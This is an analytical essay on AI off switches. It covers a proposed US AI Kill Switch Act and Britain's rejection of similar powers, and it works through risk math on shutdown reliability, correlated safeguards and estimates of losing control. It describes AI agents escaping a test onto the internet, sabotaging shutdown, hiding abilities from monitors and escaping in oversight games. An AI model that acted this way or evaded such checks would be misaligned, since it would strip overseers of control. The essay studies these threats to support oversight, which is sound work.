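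Read literally, the revenue condition would exempt a new model, because a model released this year earned nothing last year. Whether a new model is exempt in practice depends largely on whether regulators count revenue for each model separately or for all of a company's models together. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) could settle this when it updates the definitions, which the bill requires within 90 days and every year after that.

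**What companies must be able to do.** DHS would have to write rules within 90 days that require each covered company to keep the technical ability to:

- stop the system from producing output
- end users' access to it
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that pose a risk
- shut the system down.

Companies would also have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning of it. DHS would only have to consider requiring the staged measures, such as throttling, so the final rules might leave them out. DHS would also have to consider whether such measures could disrupt critical infrastructure.

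**What counts as an incident.** Four kinds of event are covered incidents if they happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". (Red-teaming means attacking or provoking a system in a controlled setting to find its faults.)

- Something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage.
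- The system conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- A "loss-of-control scenario" occurs, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The bill gives four examples of a loss-of-control scenario: a system disobeys instructions in a high-stakes setting, changes its safety restrictions without permission, subverts a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, or gains unauthorised access to its own weights. The definition sets no minimum level of harm and does not require control to be hard to regain. It is therefore much broader than the one Stix and colleagues recommend, and might cover a shopping agent that bought something against its user's wishes. The advantage of a broad definition is that officials could act on early signs, before anyone was hurt.

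After consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, DHS may issue an emergency order if it determines that a covered incident has occurred. The order can require the company to take proportionate action, up to a full shutdown. The company must preserve the weights and records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has complied. DHS must then verify compliance and report to Congress. Preserving the weights lets officials study the system and restore it if they were wrong, but someone has to guard a model that may be dangerous.

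**Appeals and penalties.** The company has 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, and must obey the order in the meantime. If DHS doesn't answer within five days, the request is denied. The company can challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days, but the court has no deadline for its decision. Fines for violating the law could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violations of the emergency provisions. A company that earned more than $7.3 billion a year from a system would lose more than $20 million a day by turning it off, so the fine alone might not be enough to make it obey. DHS could also refer the case to the Attorney General, who could sue.

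Lieu's office says the bill addresses the problems behind both the Hugging Face attack and the June withdrawal, but it isn't clear that DHS could have used its emergency power in either case. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the attack began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released. A lawyer could argue that the test ended when the agents broke out onto the internet, but the exemption for "other structured testing" is vague enough to dispute. In June, the government objected to what the models could do, but an ability that nobody has used or concealed is not a covered incident.

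Congress could fix the testing problem by ending the exemption as soon as an AI affects systems outside the test. Giving DHS power over a model because of its capabilities alone would be a bigger step, close to a licensing system.

At the end of November 2026, the bill was still in the House Committee on Homeland Security. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. After that, someone would have to reintroduce it. His prospects may improve then, because Democrats will control the House and have elected him to their fourth-highest post there. Broadband Breakfast reports that he is also drafting a bill on AI testing and audits.

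### Britain's refusal

British politicians proposed similar powers as amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The UK Parliament's *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, proposed by the MP Alex Sobel, defined an emergency as one where a minister has reasonable grounds to believe that a security or operational failure has hit an important computer system and that an AI in a data centre caused or contributed to it. The AI need not have acted autonomously. In the House of Lords, the Liberal Democrat Tim Clement-Jones proposed powers to shut down dangerous AI systems and data centres. He called them a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*.

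The government refused in September 2026 because, according to the Cabinet Office, the country "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'*). This is correct if "AI" means every system that British people use, since American companies run many of them on servers abroad. It is a weaker answer to the amendments, because they concerned data centres and the AI systems in them. A British minister could order a data centre in Britain to disconnect a system, and NEPIC's guide suggests that this would usually work.

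The government still wants people to be able to intervene. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 30 November 2026) sets out four guardrails for AI, one of which is that people can tell when it is going wrong "and step in". Andy Burnham hopes to reach international agreement on them through the G20, the group of major economies that Britain will chair in 2027. The cybersecurity bill would cover data centres and require reports of serious attacks within 24 hours. The AI Kill Switch Act's 15-day limit looks slow next to that deadline and to the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted about two days.

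An international agreement could cover systems that a British order can't reach, but it takes longer, and Britain could have adopted a domestic power while it negotiated. The case for waiting for an agreement is stronger if the main danger comes from models run abroad.

### Misuse, disruption, sabotage and reach

A government could use an off switch against a company it disliked, or against another country. TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World's Most Powerful* warns that the power could become a political or commercial weapon if it is too concentrated, and would be useless in an emergency if it is spread among too many people. The AI Kill Switch Act has safeguards, including proportionality, reports to Congress and court review. But its definition of an incident is so broad that officials could often find one, and the company would have to stay offline while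 it appealed. A narrower definition or a deadline for the court would help. The danger of misuse would remain even without such a law, since the government acted without one in June.

A shutdown would also harm people who depend on the system. The bill partly addresses this by having DHS consider backups and the risk to infrastructure. But its duties apply to AI companies, not to the users of their products, so hospitals and banks would have to prepare their own fallbacks.

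The switch itself would be a target. A rogue AI that stole the signing key for chip licences could authorise its own chips, while a hostile state might prefer to stop everyone else's. Splitting the key among several organisations makes theft harder, but the more signatures a licence needs, the fewer holders it takes to sabotage the system. If there are five holders and a licence needs three signatures, a thief has to steal three keys, and any three holders can stop every chip by refusing to sign. If a licence needs four signatures, a thief has to steal four keys, but any two holders can stop every chip.

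Gruetzemacher's rule that a damaged circuit breaker should disconnect the system has the same drawback, because an attacker can cause a shutdown by damaging the breaker. Separate switches for different regions and services would limit the harm, but stopping everything would then require more orders. Where a sudden stop could kill people, as in a hospital, the safe default might be to switch to an older system rather than disconnect.

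A switch in a company's data centre cannot stop copies of a model that other people have downloaded. A developer that only posts weights online might not count as a covered company, because it offers no hosted service. DHS would have to consider how companies release their weights when it updates the definitions, so it could extend the rules to such developers, but it could not recall the downloaded copies. The rules would also be hard to enforce on foreign companies, since American officials can't inspect a data centre in China without China's consent.

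Supporters can reply that the most capable models are still closed and mostly American. Shutting down a dangerous one would give people time to repair vulnerable systems and look for ways to detect similar models before open-weight models caught up. A shutdown order would help less if the model's weights had already leaked.

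## How the loss of an off switch changes the risk calculation

An off switch limits the harm an AI can do after something goes wrong, and this can decide whether the AI is worth running. Four simple calculations illustrate why. Their numbers are invented, so they do not show how dangerous AI is, but they make it easier to see which assumptions matter most.

### The value of being able to stop

Suppose an AI system brings a benefit of 10 with probability 0.99 and causes a disaster worth −5,000 with probability 0.01. Its expected value, which is the sum of the outcomes after multiplying each by its probability, is

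0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 5,000 = −40.1.

The system isn't worth running, although it does well 99 times out of 100. Now suppose its operator has a switch that cuts the loss in a disaster to 20, and that works 95% of the time. The expected value becomes

0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × (0.95 × 20 + 0.05 × 5,000) ≈ 7.2.

The switch is therefore worth about 47, and it makes the system worth running. The switch must work about 80.5% of the time for the system to break even.

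As *Metis AI* (2026) explains, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that when a decision is irreversible and its results are uncertain, keeping the ability to act differently later has value. An ordinary expected-value calculation leaves this value out if it treats the decision as final. But not every later choice has such value. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a paper on when companies should adopt AI, repeats a warning from management research that an option needs a credible right to act, a limited downside and a real decision to make later. An off switch fails this test if its owner would never press it, or if the harm could be unlimited by the time they pressed it.

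Reaching 95% reliability is also harder than it sounds. Stopping an AI takes five steps, from noticing the problem to confirming that nothing is still running. If each step works 95% of the time, independently of the others, the whole sequence works only 77% of the time, which is below the break-even point. To reach 95% overall, each step has to work about 99% of the time.

Some real off switches are far more reliable than that. The *Westinghouse Reactor Protection System Executive Summary*, from a study of American nuclear reactors between 1984 and 1995, estimates that the automatic shutdown system in one common design would fail about 2.2 times in 100,000 demands. A switch that reliable would raise the expected value in the example to 9.7. But the analysts had about 15,000 recorded events to review, and no AI company has a comparable record. A reactor also doesn't look for ways around its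 shutdown system, as an advanced AI might.

The calculation assumes that the switch is equally reliable in every disaster. Suppose instead that half the disasters are ordinary malfunctions, where the switch works 99% of the time, and half involve an AI that has spread or resists shutdown, where it works 50% of the time. The switch then works 74.5% of the time overall, and the expected value falls to −3. An operator who ran drills only for ordinary malfunctions would measure 99% reliability and think the system safer than it is.

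A switch may also encourage people to take bigger risks. In the example, the system breaks even at a 0.2% probability of disaster without a switch and at 3.6% with the 95% switch. An operator could therefore accept a system 18 times as likely to cause a disaster, which would cancel the whole benefit of the switch.

*AI Safety* (2024) takes this worry further. It assumes that AI will eventually fail and that the damage it could do rises steeply until then, and concludes that safety measures that only delay the failure make it worse. The conclusion follows if both assumptions are right, but inevitable failure is a very strong assumption. A working off switch also stops some failures while they are small, and people can use the time gained by a delay to fix the causes.

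### Stopping time and heavy tails

A switch that works may still work too late. Suppose harm starts at *D*₀ and grows at a constant rate *g*, so that after time *t* it has reached *D*₀e^(*gt*). People stop it at a random moment, with the same chance in every hour that passes. If they do so at rate *m*, the average stopping time is 1/*m*, and the chance that the harm is still growing after time *t* is e^(−*mt*). Harm takes ln(*x*/*D*₀)/*g* to reach a level *x*. Putting that time into the previous expression gives

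P(harm exceeds *x*) = (*x*/*D*₀)^(−*m*/*g*).

The expected harm is *D*₀ × *m*/(*m* − *g*) if *m* is greater than *g*. Otherwise it has no finite value. For example, suppose the harm starts at $1 million and doubles every day, so that it would take about ten days to reach $1 billion:

| Average stopping time | Chance that harm passes $1 billion | Expected harm with no ceiling | Expected harm with a ceiling of $550 trillion |
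|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 2 in a billion | $1.5 million | $1.5 million |
| 24 hours | 0.005% | $3.3 million | $3.3 million |
| 36 hours | 0.13% | No finite value | $31 million |
| 48 hours | 0.7% | No finite value | $980 million |

If incidents take an average of 12 hours to stop, only 14% of those still running at any moment will last another day, which more than offsets the harm doubling over that day. If they take an average of 48 hours, 61% will last another day, so the harm grows faster than the chance of an incident lasting that long falls. The two effects balance at an average of about 35 hours.

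Real losses have a ceiling, because an AI can't destroy more than exists. The table uses a ceiling of $550 trillion, the top of the damage scale that Stix and colleagues used for loss-of-control scenarios. With a ceiling of $1 trillion, the expected harm at 48 hours would be about $170 million instead of $980 million. A ceiling keeps the expected harm finite, but for slow responders it still depends heavily on the size of the worst possible disaster, which nobody can learn from ordinary incidents.

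At an average of 48 hours, half of all incidents would cost less than $2.6 million. But with the $550 trillion ceiling, the 0.7% of incidents that cost more than $1 billion would account for 98% of the expected harm. When rare, very large losses make up much of the expected total, the distribution is said to have a heavy tail. A company would have a 71% chance of seeing no billion-dollar loss in its first 50 incidents, and might conclude that its losses were small.

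Other fields have long used the same mathematics. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* describes work by Reed and Hughes on groups that grow exponentially and die out at random times, such as populations of organisms. The sizes of these groups when they die out follow a power law, as the harm does in the example. *On the Emergence of a Power Law in the Distribution of COVID-19 Cases* (2020) uses random growth and differences in the age of local outbreaks to explain why a few American counties had so many of the cases. It also points out that such growth does not produce a power law if it stops at a fixed time.

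A deadline for stopping the harm can therefore matter more than a good average time. If a team always stopped the harm after exactly 48 hours, every incident would cost $4 million. OpenAI's 30-minute rule works this way as long as there is an alert.

A few slow responses can also greatly raise the risk of a very costly incident while having little effect on the average stopping time. Suppose people stop 95% of incidents in an average of 12 hours and the other 5%, which are harder to detect, in an average of 48. The overall average is 13.8 hours, but the chance that an incident passes $1 billion is more than 10,000 times what it would be if every incident had an average stopping time of 13.8 hours.

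The weakest assumption is probably that an incident's growth rate and the chance of stopping it stay constant. A large incident attracts more responders, but it may also damage the communications they need. Forest fires pose a similar problem because crews try to put them out while they are still growing. Reed and McKelvey studied fire records from six regions of North America, using a model based on the ratio of extinguishing to growth. A constant ratio would produce a power law for fire sizes, which did not appear to fit the records. *Wildfire Prediction to Inform Fire Management* (2013), which reviews their model, explains that the largest fires can still follow a power law if the ratio settles at a positive value as fires grow. If the same is true of AI, the size of the worst losses depends mainly on how well people can stop an incident that is already large.

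Researchers may not be able to tell from past losses whether the tail is heavy enough to worry about. *Power-law size distributions in geoscience revisited* (2018) found that both a power law and a log-normal distribution fitted data on wildfires in Angola. The two imply very different risks, because a log-normal always has a finite average and its largest events eventually become much rarer than under a power law. Researchers have far fewer AI incidents than wildfires to study.

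Heavy tails may also have causes other than slow responses. In *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, Perrier (2025) analyses how random fluctuations near a critical threshold can push an AI system into a sudden, large change, and finds conditions under which the resulting damage is heavy-tailed.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, finds that incidents per unit of AI use appear to be falling while the largest losses per incident appear to be rising. It warns that losses could become heavy-tailed if people make little effort to control the worst risks. Insurers normally make their losses more predictable by selling many policies. But if one loss can be far larger than all the others, each new policy may add more catastrophic risk than its premium covers. Most of the losses behind this warning, such as wrongful-death claims, don't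 involve an AI that nobody could turn off, so they are weak evidence about loss of control.

### Losses that nobody can reverse

Putting a price on every loss treats a permanent disaster as merely a very expensive one. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of losing control for good. The chance of avoiding this for 50 years is 0.99 to the power of 50, or about 61%, so the chance of a permanent loss is about 39%. People could study a recoverable disaster and make a second one less likely, as crash investigations helped make aviation much safer. After a permanent loss of control, nobody would be in a position to apply the lesson, so *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) recommends asking in advance what could go wrong.

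Sienicki and Sienicki separate the chance of a catastrophe from the chance that people never recover from it. A 5% yearly chance of catastrophe and a 20% chance of never recovering from one would give the 1% in the example. An off switch could reduce either number, by preventing a catastrophe or by ending it while people still have the means to rebuild. Sienicki and Sienicki separately count permanent losses that happen without a catastrophe, including a gradual loss of human influence. They point out that failure to recover by a certain date doesn't prove a loss is permanent. Anyone who claims a loss is permanent has to explain why every realistic route to recovery would be closed.

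The 39% figure assumes that the yearly risk stays at 1% for 50 years. If that risk instead fell by a tenth each year, the total chance of a permanent loss would never exceed 10%. If it stayed at 1% indefinitely, the loss would eventually become almost certain. Long-run safety therefore requires the yearly risk to keep falling fast enough, because a low starting risk on its own would only delay the loss.

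Uncertainty about the yearly risk also changes the total risk. Suppose the yearly risk is equally likely to be 0% or 2%, which still averages 1%. The chance of a permanent loss within 50 years is then about 32% instead of 39%. People would learn only slowly from surviving. After 50 safe years, there would still be a 27% chance that the higher figure was correct. People could learn much more from near misses, as long as somebody recorded and investigated them.

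Calendar time may also be the wrong unit for measuring risk. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, distinguishes the danger of operating a model of a given ability, which builds up month by month, from the danger of each advance to a stronger model. Slower development spreads the same advances over more months, so it increases the danger from operation and leaves the danger from advances unchanged, unless people use the time to make AI safer. In Gan's scenario, which relies on the AI Futures Project's judgements, development at full speed has a 75% chance of leading to an irreversible loss of control. A lab that does safety research first, and uses its spare computing power for safety during development, reduces this to 8%, even if the research is much less productive than the scenario assumes. Gan stresses that nobody has measured how productive safety research is.

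*AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) calculates risk per action rather than per unit of time. If each action has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing an irreversible loss, and AI systems take a million such actions a day, the chance of at least one loss in a year is about 31%. This figure holds only if the actions are independent. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, which would make years with a loss less common but more damaging.

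Some actions, such as sending a payment or publishing a secret, can't be undone. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) prove that in their model, no amount of monitoring lowers the chance of such an action, and only prevention does. By prevention they mean blocking a dangerous action before the agent starts work, for example by removing its access to payments.

The result follows almost directly from the assumption that monitoring can't intercept the action. That assumption is reasonable for a payment that goes through immediately. But if a bank holds every large payment for an hour, the payment can be reversed during that hour, so an off switch can be useful. Deciding which actions need a delay is itself a form of prevention, and people have to do it before the agent runs.

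The value of avoiding a permanent loss depends on how much weight people give to the future. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calculates that a planner would in some cases give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid even a small risk of such a loss.

### Safeguards that fail together

Developers try to reduce the risk by using several safeguards, so that one can work when another fails. If five independent safeguards each fail 10% of the time, all five fail together once in 100,000 times:

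0.1⁵ = 0.00001.

But suppose there is also a 1% chance of an event that defeats all five, such as an attacker getting hold of one password that controls them all. The total becomes

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00001 ≈ 1%.

The shared cause makes complete failure about 1,000 times as likely. Engineers call this common-cause failure and must account for it in a probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates the chance of an accident from the chances of the failures that lead to it.

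A sixth safeguard that also failed 10% of the time would hardly change the total if the same event defeated it. A safeguard that failed half the time but did not share that weakness would cut the total to about 0.5%. A safeguard's independence from the others can therefore matter more than its reliability.

In the reactor study, about 95% of the estimated chance that automatic shutdown fails came from common causes, and nearly half came from the simultaneous failure of two electronic cards, one in each of two parallel sets of equipment. In 1989, maintenance work disabled both cards at a plant that was already shut down. Letting operators shut the reactor down by hand cut the estimated chance of failure by about 75%, mainly because the manual signal bypasses those cards.

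AI safeguards may share more weaknesses than reactor parts do. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) checked seven methods of making AI systems safe against seven conditions in which such methods might fail, such as a sudden jump in AI's abilities or developers' unwillingness to make sacrifices for safety. They tentatively conclude that the methods share many of these weaknesses, though not all. They recommend prioritizing research on methods that fail in different circumstances, even if those methods are less reliable individually. Their analysis is theoretical, so it can't show how often the methods would fail together.

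In Anthropic's test of its own monitoring, 20 of the 40 simulated attacks escaped detection in all ten runs. Even on the most pessimistic reading of the other results, the average run missed at most 77% of the attacks. If the misses had been independent, at most about three attacks would have escaped all ten runs. Repeating the check therefore added little protection against the attacks that the monitoring was bad at recognising.

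Using several copies of one model has the same weakness. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) gave agents forecasting questions and found a correlation of about 0.68 between the errors of agents built on the same model. The number of independent forecasters that ten such agents are worth is

10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.68) ≈ 1.4.

Nagaraj and Lee similarly conclude that when many agents are built on a shared model, adding more of them doesn't reduce the risk that a fault in the model affects them all.

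Switching to another company's model may help less than one would expect. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. It suggests overlapping training data as one cause. Programs written by AI also tend to share faults. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus had five coding agents, using 23 models, write 48 versions of the same program, and many of the versions failed in the same cases. If AI writes, reviews and tests a shutdown system, all three steps could miss the same flaw.

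High correlations don't always mean that models are unusually alike. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo (2026) points out that two models will agree more often than chance predicts if both get the easy questions right and the hard ones wrong. This is a good objection to claims that models agree too much, but it doesn't make relying on several monitors any safer. If an attack is hard for all of them to detect, they will all miss it, whatever the reason.

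The safeguards in a shutdown plan can share a weakness even if the plan involves no AI. An operator might be able to cut the power, cancel an agent's passwords, close its cloud account and refuse to renew its chips' licences. If the operator would use any of these four safeguards only after the same alarm, a missed alarm defeats them all. A chip licence that expires unless somebody renews it manually doesn't depend on the alarm in the same way.

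Counting failures also misses accidents in which no component fails. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) argues that people can lose control of a system even when every component behaves as intended, because the danger lies in how the components interact. For example, one program might pause any agent that behaves suspiciously, while another replaces any agent that stops working. Both programs do their jobs, but the suspicious work continues under a new agent. Neither program has a fault that a failure rate could measure, so engineers would have to study the two together to find the problem.

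## How the probability of losing control is estimated

The calculations so far used invented probabilities. Real ones are hard to estimate because nobody has built a superintelligence. People who want a number often point to a calculation from the Second World War.

In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller asked colleagues working on the atomic bomb whether its heat could start a runaway fusion reaction in the atmosphere and burn it up. They concluded that it could not, and the United States tested the bomb in July 1945. Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at MIT, wants AI companies to make a similar calculation before they release a superintelligence. He calls the probability that people lose control of one the "Compton constant", after Arthur Compton, one of the bomb project's scientific leaders. In The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025), he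 said that companies "have to calculate the percentage" and that feeling good about their systems was not enough. His own calculation gave a 90% probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat.

### Where Compton's number came from

Compton's number comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed him, and it now circulates in three versions. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* and the Guardian put the calculated risk at slightly less than one in three million. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), in which Tegmark and his students define the Compton constant, gives thirty in a million. But according to Kent's *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003) and Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* (2023), Buck's article gave three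 in a million.

Buck also presented the number as a limit. Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of catastrophe had been greater than three in a million, and the calculation came out slightly lower. Quoting the number as "one in three million" reverses the wording and makes the risk nine times smaller.

Probably no calculation produced such a figure. Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical division, said Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. Nautilus doubts how much of the interview took place, since many of the quotations match Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word. Because Compton never corrected the article, Kent infers that he did say something of the kind. When Kent asked in 2000, Bethe suggested that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head".

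The physicists had compared how fast burning air would produce energy with how fast it would lose it. The losses were greater at every temperature, so a fire would go out. They argued that ignition was impossible and did not estimate a probability. The Livermore weapons laboratory repeated the work in 1975 with better computers and assumptions chosen to favour a fire. *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (Batzel, 1975) reported that the reactions died out after adding less than 2.5% to the energy of the explosion.

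The history is a poor model for Tegmark's proposal because the physicists had a well-tested theory of the process they feared, while nobody has a comparable theory of how a superintelligence would behave.

### Games between a weaker overseer and a stronger AI

Engels and colleagues tried to find a substitute by measuring scalable oversight, in which weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones. Several companies hope to control very capable AI this way. In the experiments, language models played games in two roles: a Guard, which tries to keep control, and a Houdini, which tries to defeat it. Each model received a rating for each role on the Elo scale, which chess players use. If the ratings are *E*_G and *E*_H, the Guard wins with probability

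1 / (1 + 10^((*E*_H − *E*_G)/400)).

Equal players each win half the time, and a Guard 400 points behind wins 9% of the time. The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's score for general ability, which they took from a website where people vote on which of two AI answers is better.

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Who gains more from greater general ability | Guard's success at a general gap of 400 points |
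|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers must find the one secret enemy among them | The Guard | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge must pick the true answer after two models argue opposite sides | The Guard | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a harmful change that another model has hidden in a program | The Houdini | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping a fictional company | The Guard | 9.4% |

The debate result looks much better than the others partly because a judge who guesses at random is right half the time. In Backdoor Code, more capable models won more often because more of their altered programs worked, but their working backdoors were no harder to spot.

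In nested oversight, a trusted model checks one that is slightly stronger. If the stronger model passes, it becomes the trusted model that checks the next one, and so on up to the most capable AI. The oversight succeeds only if every step does. The success rates in the table already assume that the Guard uses the best available number of steps.

For example, suppose the most capable AI is 1,000 points above the first overseer, skill at the game rises point for point with general ability, and the game gives the overseer a 600-point advantage when both sides are equally able. If the first overseer checks the most capable AI directly, it is 400 points behind and succeeds 9% of the time. With five steps, each overseer checks an AI 200 points more capable than itself. It is then 400 points ahead and succeeds 91% of the time, so all five succeed 62% of the time. Further steps hardly help, because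 each adds another chance to fail. If the game favours the AI under supervision, a single step is best.

### What a 90% estimate has to assume

In three of the four games, oversight fails 86% to 91% of the time, which is close to Tegmark's 90%. But The Guardian does not explain his calculation, and the paper's main text contains no such estimate. Anyone who wanted to get from these games to a 90% chance of losing control of a superintelligence would need several further assumptions:

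- The superintelligence is about 400 points above the best trusted overseer. At a larger gap, the success rates would be lower still.
- The trends continue beyond the models tested. Fewer than 300 points separate the strongest and weakest models that the researchers list, so even the 400-point results are extrapolations.
- The games resemble real oversight. In Wargames, another language model decides whether the escape succeeds, and describing an escape is much easier than carrying one out.
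- Failures at different steps are independent.
- Nothing else would stop the AI, and people could not recover from a failure.
- The AI is trying to escape. A Houdini has instructions to defeat its Guard, but a real AI might have no such aim.

The last assumption makes the biggest difference. If a superintelligence had only a one-in-five chance of working against its overseers, a 90% failure rate would become an 18% chance of losing control. The experiment can't measure that first chance, which depends on what training does to an AI's aims.

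Engels and colleagues describe their work as a first small step and want others to repeat it in realistic settings. They also point out that developers would run the risk again with each new round of oversight. If every round has the same chance *p* of a permanent loss of control, the number of rounds after which control is as likely lost as kept is

ln(1/2) / ln(1 − *p*).

This is 69 rounds if *p* is 1%, and fewer than seven if it is 10%.

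### The chance that the calculation is wrong

A company that followed Tegmark's advice might report a reassuringly tiny number. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why nobody should take such a number at face value. A calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe *if the argument behind it is sound*. The full probability is

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if flawed) × P(flawed).

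Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. Readers think there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The total risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

Mistakes are not rare. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every paper were scrutinized as closely as those in the top journals. Hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though patients' lives can depend on the calculation. A model may also leave out something important, or the theory behind it may be wrong. The report on igniting the atmosphere allowed for this when it mentioned a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in a more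 complicated way than the analysis covered.

For AI, the theory is the weakest part of the estimate. If a company calculated a one-in-a-billion risk of losing control, but there was a 1% chance that its argument was flawed and a 1% chance of disaster if it was, the total risk would be about one in ten thousand. Lowering the calculated risk to one in a trillion would barely change that total. A separate argument that relied on different assumptions would help more, as the later recalculation did for the bomb.

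The same correction lowers very high estimates. If Tegmark's argument for a 90% risk has an even chance of being sound, and the risk is 10% if it is unsound, the overall risk is 50%.

### Multiplying the steps to disaster

One way to estimate the probability of disaster is to split the path to it into steps, estimate the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiply these probabilities. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith did this for the period up to 2070 in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He considered AI systems that outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy and persuasion, and that can plan and act using a model of the world.

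| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that do | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in harmful ways, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
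| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith first put the total at about 5%, and in 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. He warned that these were subjective probabilities for "imprecisely operationalized claims". Small errors in his six figures compound because he multiplies them together. Lowering each figure by a tenth would cut the total almost in half.

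The first premise looks much more likely now than it did in 2021, given how fast AI has improved. If it were certain and nothing else changed, the total would rise to about 8%. But rapid progress should also affect the later premises. For instance, it leaves less time to work on safety and provides more evidence about how capable models behave.

Yudkowsky has criticised this method because the result depends on how many steps the story is divided into. Multiplying six steps at 90% each gives 53%, while ten give 35%. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) covers similar ground to Carlsmith but adds claims, such as that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or in use. Splitting a premise this way doesn't distort the result if people raise the later probabilities to reflect what they have already assumed. In practice, they may find it hard to judge a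 fifth step as if four unlikely ones had already happened.

A chain of probabilities can also give too low an estimate because it covers only one route to disaster. Carlsmith left out disasters in which no AI seeks power, such as a gradual transfer of decisions to machines. Sienicki and Sienicki describe several routes to extinction, permanent collapse and permanent loss of human influence, but decline to assign a probability to any of them. They argue that each link needs its own evidence, and that a severe accident does not show that people would also fail to intervene and recover. Their caution is sensible, but it leaves readers unable to tell whether they consider the danger remote or pressing.

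### Borrowing methods from engineering

Engineers have used chains like this for decades. In a probabilistic risk assessment, they start with an event that could lead to an accident, estimate how often it happens, and multiply that frequency by the chance that each barrier fails. Wisakanto and colleagues adapted the method to AI in 2025, in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*.

Suppose a company's agents gain access they shouldn't have 20 times a year. Monitoring misses half of these cases, an agent in one missed case in ten copies a model to outside machines, and defenders fail to remove the copies one time in a hundred. The expected number of permanent escapes is

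20 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.01 a year.

A company could estimate the first number from its incident logs, the second from planted test agents, and the third from experiments. The fourth is largely guesswork, because nobody has made a realistic attempt to remove an AI that is trying to survive. If defenders failed one time in ten, the answer would be ten times as high. The method's estimates are therefore best for incidents that people can contain, and become less reliable as incidents get closer to permanent loss of control. Even the early numbers may be misleading if one cause defeats several barriers.

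Hazard analysis identifies how losses could occur without estimating their probability. Barrett and colleagues apply STPA, a technique engineers use in safety-critical industries. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who controls what, and through which signals. Finally, they look for unsafe control actions and the ways each could come about.

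A control action can be unsafe in four ways, all of which apply to an off switch. The operator may fail to use it when needed, use it when stopping is itself dangerous, use it too late, or turn the system back on too soon. OpenAI made the fourth mistake in early July 2026, when it restarted its tests without understanding what its agents had been doing. An analyst could have identified the possibility of such a mistake without estimating its probability.

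Barrett and colleagues demonstrate their version on an imagined intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. They cover a simple case with one controller, and say it is an open question whether the method would work for superintelligence. A company can use a list of hazards to decide what to fix, but a government cannot work out from it whether the remaining risk is one in ten or one in a million.

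### Looking for comparable cases

When people can't model an event, they often estimate its probability from how frequently similar events, known as a reference class, have happened. For AI, the estimate depends almost entirely on which reference class they choose. The risk looks low if superintelligence is treated as one more new technology, because no invention has wiped out humanity. It looks higher if superintelligence is treated as a more capable competitor, since other human species and many large animals died out after modern humans spread. The historical record is also biased, because nobody would be alive to study it if humanity had become extinct.

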